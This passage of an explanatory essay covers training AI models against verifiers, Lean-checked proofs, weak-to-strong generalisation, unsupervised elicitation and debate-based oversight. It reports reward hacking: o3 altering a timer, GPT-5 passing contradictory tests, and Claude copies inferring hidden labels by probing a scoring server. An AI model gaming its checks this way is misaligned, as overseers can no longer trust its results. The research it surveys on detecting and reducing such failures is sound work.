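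The limit argument fails here, because nobody explained or demonstrated anything to AlphaGo Zero. The mathematical results of 2026 are harder to dismiss as coming from a small, closed world, which is how a defender of the argument might dismiss Go.

One of them concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371. The exponent cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, that the limit is exactly 9/4. For very large matrices, doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 2^2.25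 ≈ 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 for the school method. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network is smaller than another theorem allows.

No mathematician could have demonstrated this proof, because nobody had one. If mathematicians had rewarded the attempts that looked most promising, they would probably have favoured those aiming at 2. A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not mathematicians expected the result. Another OpenAI model overturned a similar expectation about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and according to OpenAI most mathematicians had accepted this for decades. The model found arrangements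 with many more pairs.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, these models had learned from a great deal of mathematics that people had written, and OpenAI's work on matrices drew on a theory of Strassen's. People may also have contributed to particular proofs. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's Claude model on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this. The matrix and unit-distance results are clearer examples.

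### What people still supplied

People still choose the question and build the checker for such a proof. The usual checker is Lean, a programming language in which a proof must be detailed enough for a small program to check every step. A second program, Comparator, confirms that the proof proves exactly the given statement and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

This leaves people with much less to read. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results in 249 pages. The company said, as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that its model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then translated each into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who trusts the checker needs to examine only 12 formal statements. On the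 Lean project's public leaderboard, people likewise review each new problem and Comparator checks the solutions.

Someone still has to read the statements. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone types this into Lean and forgets the word "positive", a model could disprove the typed statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. The checker would accept this disproof, which is valid for the statement as typed but not for Fermat's theorem.

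The formal statement of the matrix result is short enough to read. It describes methods that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one step, and requires every entry of the answer to be exactly right. It defines the exponent by how fast the number of steps has to grow with n. It leaves out division, which the 111-page manuscript allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that methods can avoid division without changing the exponent, at least over infinite number systems. The checker has not confirmed everything in the manuscript. For example, it has not confirmed the exact minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry that it had not put into Lean, after someone found a sign error.

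### When a wrong program passes

A proof covers every case that its statement describes, but a test suite covers only the cases it includes. Suppose engineers want a program that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. They test it on 2023, 2024 and 2000.

| Year | Correct answer | Program A: "yes" if divisible by 4 | Program B: "no" for 2023 and 1900, otherwise "yes" |
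|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No | No | No |
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1900 | No | Yes (wrong) | No |
| 2025 | No | No | Yes (wrong) |

Both programs pass the three tests. Adding a test for 1900 exposes program A but not program B, which just contains the answers to the tests. Program A is wrong about only three years in every 400, so testing ten years picked at random would expose it about 7% of the time. Someone who knows the rule for years ending in 00 would pick 1900 straight away, but a programmer would need that same knowledge to write the program by hand. The engineers no longer have to specify how to do the task, but they still have to write tests that define a correct result.

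Gaps in the tests do more damage on harder problems. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 1% of faulty programs. If a model writes a correct program half the time, 5,000 correct programs and 50 faulty ones pass out of 10,000 attempts, so about 1% of the programs that training reinforces are faulty. If the model is right only 1% of the time, 100 correct programs and 99 faulty ones pass, so about half of the programs that training reinforces are faulty.

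Program B is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the teaching signal without doing what the teacher wanted. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model did this in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, METR asked for a faster program, and the model altered the timer instead. On another set, mostly of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR suspected that the rate was higher on the first set because the model could see the scoring code.

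ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from the same year, measures the behaviour by changing tests so that they contradict the written instructions. Any program that passes has therefore broken the instructions. On one version, built from real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Hiding the tests from the models nearly eliminated the cheating, but also made them worse at solving problems honestly.

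Newer models have replaced both of these, and the rates depend heavily on the tasks, so they can't be taken as typical of AI today. The problem has not disappeared, though. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi judged OpenAI's latest model very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which may not match what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression rather than a measured rate.

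A program that legitimately passes its tests may still not be good enough. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. Maintainers also care whether others can read the code, which tests do not usually measure.

### Making a task checkable in advance

Work done beforehand can make a slow-to-check task quick to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Once someone has written the key or the tests, a program can mark any number of attempts. Rewriting an old program in a new language is especially convenient, because the old program supplies the right answer for any input. Sometimes preparation helps only in part. If the question is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones will settle most answers, but someone would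 still have to look up the rest.

The preparation can take far more work than the result. The unit-distance proof was 18 pages long, but putting it into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, mainly because the proof relied on a deep earlier result that nobody had yet put into Lean. AI is reducing this work. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

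Other tasks cannot be made quick to check by writing tests in advance. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people. Choosing a research direction and making large executive decisions have the same difficulty.

When people disagree about the standard, an engineer can always find something to count, but it may be the wrong thing. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maximising the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that time exactly and train a system to increase it, but viewers may regret watching. Mathematics has this problem too when people want more than a correct answer. Spangher and colleagues found that programs checking formulas and proofs barely predicted which answers people accepted.

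### Whether the skill carries over

Karpathy wrote that when a task has no check, models must improve at it through imitation or through generalisation from other training, which he described as "fingers crossed". If training on mathematics and code also improves judgement, the lack of a check matters less. Most of the evidence on this comes from comparing how fast models improve at different kinds of work.

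METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model succeeds on in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

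These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as they note in the title of their report. METR places a task on its scale by timing people who do it. Few people can spend several days on a test, so the human times for some of the longer tasks are only estimates. The most valuable work also tends to lack an automatic check, so METR needs people to score it.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tasks of this kind that METR tried. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An earlier METR report (2026) found the same contrast inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in searching for security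 flaws, but were much weaker at strategic judgement.

Models are also improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks, so some skill from training against verifiers may carry over despite the gap. But the same models also had more training on text and human preferences, which could also explain the improvement. A better test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them against verifiers, and have judges compare their work on tasks without verifiers.

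Benchmarks can hide slow progress or exaggerate fast progress, because the tasks that are easiest to train on are also the easiest to measure. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up after models that reason at length appeared in 2024, but cautioned that its measures come mostly from programming and mathematics, and that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to verify.

Being easy to check is only one of the things that make work easy for AI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models, even though engineers can usually test code. OpenAI did not sort the tasks by how easy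 they were to check, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from training against verifiers.

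## Training a model on tasks its teacher judges badly

Suppose an AI system writes a million lines of code for a company. Tests cover only part of what the company cares about, and no engineer can read that much code closely enough to judge the rest. Those who try will probably keep missing the same kinds of fault, so a model trained on their judgments will learn to leave those faults in. Researchers can try to help people judge better, for instance by having AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. They can also accept that the judgments will be flawed and look for ways to get good work from the model anyway.

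A teacher who judges a task badly might still be able to train a model to do it well if the model already knows more than the teacher. Language models start with pretraining, in which they pick up many concepts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A model that can write complicated code has probably learned something about whether code does what its instructions ask. The teacher then only needs to show the model which concept to use.

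A music student with a good ear can hear the difference between major and minor chords before she knows the words for them. If her teacher plays some chords and names them, she will soon work out which difference he means, even if he gets one name in five wrong. She can then name chords that he would get wrong. Similarly, if pretraining has left a model only a thousand plausible concepts to choose from, ten yes-or-no signals can be enough to pick out the right one, by Turing's bound.

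Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for a small network. They treat each text as a point in a space of d dimensions, and the quality the teacher judges as one direction in that space. Pretraining has already narrowed the direction to a smaller region of s dimensions, so the number of examples the network needs grows roughly as s^1.5. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, compared with at least about 10,000 for a learner without the pretraining. But in their proof the network can't find the direction more precisely than the teacher's errors allow. The result explains why a few labels can be enough, but not how a student could beat its teacher.

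### A weak model teaching a strong one

It is hard to study people supervising a model that is better than they are, because somebody has to know the right answers to score the result. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, avoided the problem by putting a small model in the place of the human teacher. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, with some mistakes.
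2. Train a much larger pretrained model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best it can do. This is called the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

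If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75 of the gap between teacher and ceiling. A student that copies all its teacher's answers, mistakes included, scores 0, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

The largest students belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the smallest teachers were about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

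| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | About half in typical cases | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
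| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

The confidence reward made the largest difference. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, because the student could keep its own answer when the teacher's label contradicted it. When teacher and student were close in size, the reward helped little and sometimes hurt performance. The poor result on chatbot answers matters most in practice, because developers use models of people's preferences to train chatbots.

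The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and when the teacher was much smaller, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

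Burns and colleagues gave two reasons to think their results are too optimistic about people teaching stronger models. A future model that has read a great deal of human writing will be good at predicting what a person would say, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than their student models could copy a small model's mistakes. The student models had also probably seen examples of people doing similar tasks well in their pretraining text, and no such examples exist for a task that nobody does well.

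### Why a student can beat its teacher

One explanation for a student outperforming its teacher is that it can't reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for a simple kind of learner. The student's squared error is the error it would make with perfect labels plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. Suppose the teacher's squared error is 5, and the student's would be 2 with perfect labels. If the student can represent only 1 of the teacher's 5, its error is 3, which is lower than the teacher's, but if it can represent 4, its error is 6, which is higher.

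A student model of any strength can represent a systematic mistake, such as labeling every husky a wolf, so it learns such mistakes in full. Mistakes that come from the quirks of a small teacher model may not match any distinction the student makes between examples, and the student tends not to learn them.

Li and Cai also proved that a teacher cannot tell from unlabelled examples whether a student has improved on the teacher's labels. Their proof describes two situations that look identical to anyone without correct labels, although training on a given teacher helps in one and does harm in the other. A small number of reliable labels can show whether the student has improved. The number needed depends on how many teachers there are to choose between, not on the size of the student. Someone with a hard task should therefore reserve their most careful judgements for a small test set.

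Adding more labels from a poor teacher can make the student worse. In a similar simple setting, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed that a student no more capable than its teacher can outperform it, but only if the number of labels is in a middle range. With too few labels, the student learns too little, and with too many, it has enough information to reproduce the teacher's noise.

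Engineers can also throw away the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from the teacher model's internal activity, whether each of its labels was right. In one test, they trained the network on easier problems with known answers, then used it on hard mathematics problems, of which the teacher could solve only 4.3%. A student trained on the labels the network rated most likely to be right improved from 18.9% to 26.6%, close to the 27.4% it reached with correct labels. The network was less reliable when moved to a different kind of task, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

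Their results also show how the performance gap recovered can mislead. On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model in one family got 52.6% right and taught the largest, which reached 87.0% with correct labels. But the larger model already got 79.4% right before anyone taught it. An untaught student would therefore score

(79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) ≈ 0.78

Training the student on a random selection of the teacher's labels gave 86.0%, or 0.97, and training it on the trusted labels gave 87.1%, or 1.00. Because a high score can mostly reflect what the student could do on its own, Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the share of the improvement from correct labels that each method achieves: 87% for the random selection and 101% for the trusted labels.

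### Having AI search for better methods

The performance gap recovered is a single number that a program can calculate, so searching for better teaching methods can itself be a task with a verifier. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for such methods. Each copy could run experiments, share its findings with the others and send its student's answers to a server that returned the score. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student was learning to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

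Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of them recovered 0.23 of the gap. In five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the copies of Claude recovered 0.97. The researchers then applied Claude's best method to tasks that Claude had not worked on, where it recovered 0.94 on checking mathematical solutions and 0.47 on checking code. Another of Claude's methods recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this method relied heavily on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker on code.

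The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's real training system. The method first asks the untrained student for its own opinion on each pair of answers, worded in several ways. It then estimates when the teacher's labels are unreliable and relies more on the student's opinion in those cases. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The untrained Sonnet model had only weak preferences between the answers, so they were of little use for correcting the teacher's labels. The researchers suspect they asked it badly, because it had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first.

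Claude also tried reward hacking. On mathematics, one copy noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student always choose that answer. On code, a copy ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. Some copies worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts but had not predicted any of them.

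The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, since Claude could submit answers as often as it liked and so tune its methods to the test. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence. But the search depended on a server that held the correct labels, and nobody has such a server for a task that people judge badly. A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has the same limit, since it covers only faults that benchmarks or automatic audits can measure. Anthropic hopes that methods found on measurable tasks will also work on the others, but the poor result on Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution.

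### Doing without the teacher's labels

If the model already has the concept, it might not need labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples itself, and searched for the labels that fitted together best. They scored a labelled set D by

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the program hides each label in turn, uses the model to estimate that label's probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to consistency.

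They illustrate this with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests.

Here is how three ways of labelling the claims might score, with made-up probabilities and α = 5.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
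|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −2.1 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | 2 | −3.0 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.40 | 0 | −18.3 |

The labels in the top row score highest because one idea, harmlessness as people usually mean it, explains all of them. The labels in the bottom row don't contradict each other, but no single idea connects them, so the model can't predict one from the rest. If everything were labelled true, each label would be very easy to predict from the others, so that labelling would score highest if there were no penalty for contradictions.

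Real datasets have thousands of examples and far too many possible labellings to try, so the program searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on, so that the search doesn't get stuck early.

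The program can return to an example and change its label, which limits the effect of bad starting labels. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. At the end, they trained the model on the program's final labels.

This model scored 77.0% on checking mathematical solutions, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels. On spotting common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on people's labels.

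Five people read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and correctly picked the man's only about 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, as good as when it was trained on correct labels. The networks that learned to tell men's eyes from women's were trained on answers from patients' records, but here the researchers used the correct answers only to check the result.

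Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4 without human labels, and compared it with one trained on the labels Anthropic normally uses. The two did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored them, though, so a comparison judged by people would be useful.

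### Teaching an unusual preference

The researchers then built a task that the method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and made pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". The model had to label the better poem in each pair, and it was no more accurate than guessing.

The model surely knew what it means for a poem to mention the sun, but it couldn't have known that this was the concept the person cared about, and "better poem" suggested other things to it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives one reason, which is that the labels a pretrained model finds most likely together are also the ones it can describe most briefly, so the search favours the explanation that is simplest for the model. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity alone can't reveal what a person wants, but a pretrained model also brings assumptions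 from human writing about what people usually want. These assumptions help with common concepts such as correctness, but they mislead the model about people with unusual taste.

Teaching a model an unusual preference therefore still requires information from the person who has it. For the sun poems, one sentence would be enough. An editor who can't say why she likes certain stories will have to give examples of her choices, and the more her taste differs from most readers', the less work a method like this can save her. She should also check its labels on stories she has already judged, since it may learn ordinary good taste instead of hers and still appear to work.

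### Learning from the easy cases

Some teachers judge easy cases well and fail only on hard ones. They can label the easy cases, train the model on those labels, and hope that it also handles the hard cases correctly, which is known as easy-to-hard generalisation. For example, a mathematics teacher who marks school exercises reliably might train a model on those marks and then use it to mark research papers.

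Experiments have given conflicting results on how the difficulty of training data affects a model's performance on harder tasks. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier findings. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training only on easy tasks could work better than training on all tasks. Two other groups got the best results from hard data, and a third found that models do best on questions about as difficult as those they trained on.

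Kordi and colleagues suspected that the way researchers decide which questions are hard was part of the problem. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty from which models got it right. They used the formula that reward models use for people's choices, but replaced the two scores with the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They sorted the questions in each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

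Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and when the gap was wide, a model sometimes did worse than before training. Neither easy nor hard training questions worked consistently for the whole range. The researchers used seven fairly small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models might transfer more of what they learn to questions of different difficulty.

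They also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, barely matched difficulty for the models. This makes the result less discouraging for a human teacher than it looks. The teacher needs examples that people can label correctly, and if the two kinds of difficulty are nearly unrelated, many of those examples will be hard for the model. That may be one reason some earlier groups succeeded with "easy" data. The mismatch helps less on a task where the cases people can't judge also differ in kind from the ones they can, such as whole research projects rather than single calculations.

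### When the model picks out the wrong concept

Most tests of these methods use tidy datasets in which truth is the most obvious difference between the two halves. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels, and methods that use labels only for easy examples, under conditions closer to real use. No method did well under all of these conditions.

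Another feature of the data may stand out more than the truth. The researchers took statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, that had unrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When they asked for accuracy, the answers from every method except one still matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. The exception combined many probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, but it failed on a similar test with comments from news sites. Adding a note to mathematics problems saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution made little difference.

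Another difficulty is that the training examples may be nearly all of one kind. Someone who wants a model to spot malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to show it. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, every method that learned from them had an AUC of 0.75 or less at telling safe sequences from malicious ones. The mix of commands couldn't affect a probe trained only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. That probe reached an AUC of 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 with a model of 8 billion.

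Some questions also have no correct answer, and a good method should be unsure about those. The researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with claims about political values. The methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics, or more so. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their shorter account of the work, reports that one method marked every liberal answer as correct.

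Combining several methods, or adding some easy labels to the unlabelled examples, helped in some tests but not reliably. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first. They did not include weak-to-strong training or Wen's full search, but did include a method that needs less computation and gives similar labels. Better models or methods might avoid some of these failures. But the researchers noticed the failures only because they had the correct answers. If a company used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people overlook, it might discover only after serious harm that the method had learned something else.

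Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to test these methods before relying on them. Researchers would collect research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, train each copy of the model on a different set of easier tasks, and see which copy does best on the solved problems. Older models would have more such problems, because people have solved more since their training. This would be a much more realistic test than school mathematics, but it can reveal only mistakes that people have since corrected.

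## Using AI to help people judge

A teacher can try to improve flawed judgements instead of training a model on them and hoping that it knows better. Suppose an AI system writes a 400-page report concluding that an old dam will be safe for another 30 years. On page 212, it treats a water pressure in pounds per square inch as kilopascals, making the pressure look about seven times lower than it is. An official has to accept or reject the report, and she can't check every page. Other AI systems could help her by splitting the question into smaller ones, pointing out flaws, or arguing both sides for her. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight.

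### Splitting the question

The official could ask one assistant whether the measurements match the instrument records, another whether the units agree, and so on. The assistant checking units would find the mistake on page 212.

Paul Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, iterated amplification, in 2018. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of a model, each answering a smaller question. Engineers then train a new model to give the answer that the person and the copies reached together, and copies of the new model help the person with harder questions. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling the same year. In this method, people train a model on a job they can judge, such as comparing units, and that model then helps them judge the work of a more capable one.

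Both methods assume that people can break the judgement into steps and settle each step correctly, which may not hold when the judgement relies on tacit skill. Suppose the report also calls a pattern of cracks harmless. An experienced inspector might feel uneasy about the photographs but be unable to list the smaller questions that would lead someone else to share his concern. Assistants could measure every crack correctly and still miss what worried him.

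Bowkis and colleagues expect some parts to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that splitting can make up for missing expertise. For example, he thinks a huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

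### Asking for criticism

If a model reads the whole report and writes "page 212 mixes up two units of pressure", the official doesn't have to list the steps. She only has to check the page against the instrument's data sheet. This might also work for the cracks. A critic could put the photographs beside some from a dam that later failed, much as the chick-sexer Carlson circled the part of the picture that mattered.

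This approach assumes that the critic finds flaws the judge would miss, and that the judge can tell real flaws from imaginary ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes studies from 2022 and 2024 in which models' critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also reported flaws that weren't there. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics, but that their own work was harder to criticise.

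Elasky and colleagues tested critics with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and the weaker one judged whether the answers were right. In three pairs, adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the stronger model. With a critic, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

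In the other two pairs, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish that these problems were the cause, but anyone planning to use a critic can easily test for both beforehand.

### Two sides before a judge

A critic may also exaggerate, so it helps if someone can reply. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one model defends the report and another attacks it. The official picks the winner, which gets the reward.

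The method's strength is that it can reduce a long dispute to a small one. Suppose the report adds up 1,024 loads and gets the wrong total. The attacker asks the defender for the subtotal of each half. If the two subtotals add up to the wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong, so the attacker picks a wrong one and asks for the subtotals of its halves. After ten rounds a single load is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the official looks it up. She has checked ten small additions and one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that a judge can decide correctly after reading a very small part of a debate.

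Debate assumes that the truthful side has an advantage in convincing the judge, and theoretical work often includes part of this assumption. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as a device that answers yes or no, and the aim is to consult it rarely. Consulting the device less often doesn't help if it gives wrong answers about cracks.

The attacker may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, the defender splits a false claim into a hundred smaller ones, only one of them false, and neither side can work out which. The paper proposes letting the attacker give probabilities instead, so he can say that each claim is 99% likely to be true but that they cannot all be true.

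### Experiments with human judges

The first results were encouraging. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered difficult questions much better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested an explanation for part of this. People may have answered the factual questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers, and copies an assistant that is right 60% of the time on the others, gets 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76% without catching any of its mistakes. This strategy does no better than the assistant alone when the assistant knows everything the person knows.

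Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which this strategy would gain little. In one, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always copying its answers. Reading arguments for both answers first made no difference overall, although it seemed to help when the model was wrong.

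In the other, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing the model's answer. Half also got a model-written list of points to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

What the judge sees matters a great deal. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by a chatbot. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, more than people managed. But on the 280 where it was least confident, people did better, so it made sense to rely on people for those. The researchers then compared nine forms of help, and measured how accurate people were on the 280:

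- Search results with quoted evidence, but no verdict, raised individual accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.
- The fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped when it was right, but led people to accept its mistakes, so there was no clear gain overall.
- Two opposing write-ups, a kind of one-round debate, did not help.

Accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3% when people who saw the evidence decided the doubtful sentences by majority vote and the fact-checker decided the rest. But as these people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

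Early debate experiments also had mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate worked best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found smaller gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the debaters finding the right passage.

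The best recent evidence for debate with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 507 people who were not experts chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half started with a false belief about the topic. The participants then read arguments by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

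| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for one answer, assigned in advance | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate are statistically significant, but the people who read debates began about 10 points below those who had an adviser, so they had more room to improve. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Letting people discuss a debate with each other did not make them more accurate. Results for AI judges were mixed, and some became less accurate after a debate.

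### Training with a critic

Experiments on judging don't show what happens when a model is trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions, and used the true answers only to measure the results.

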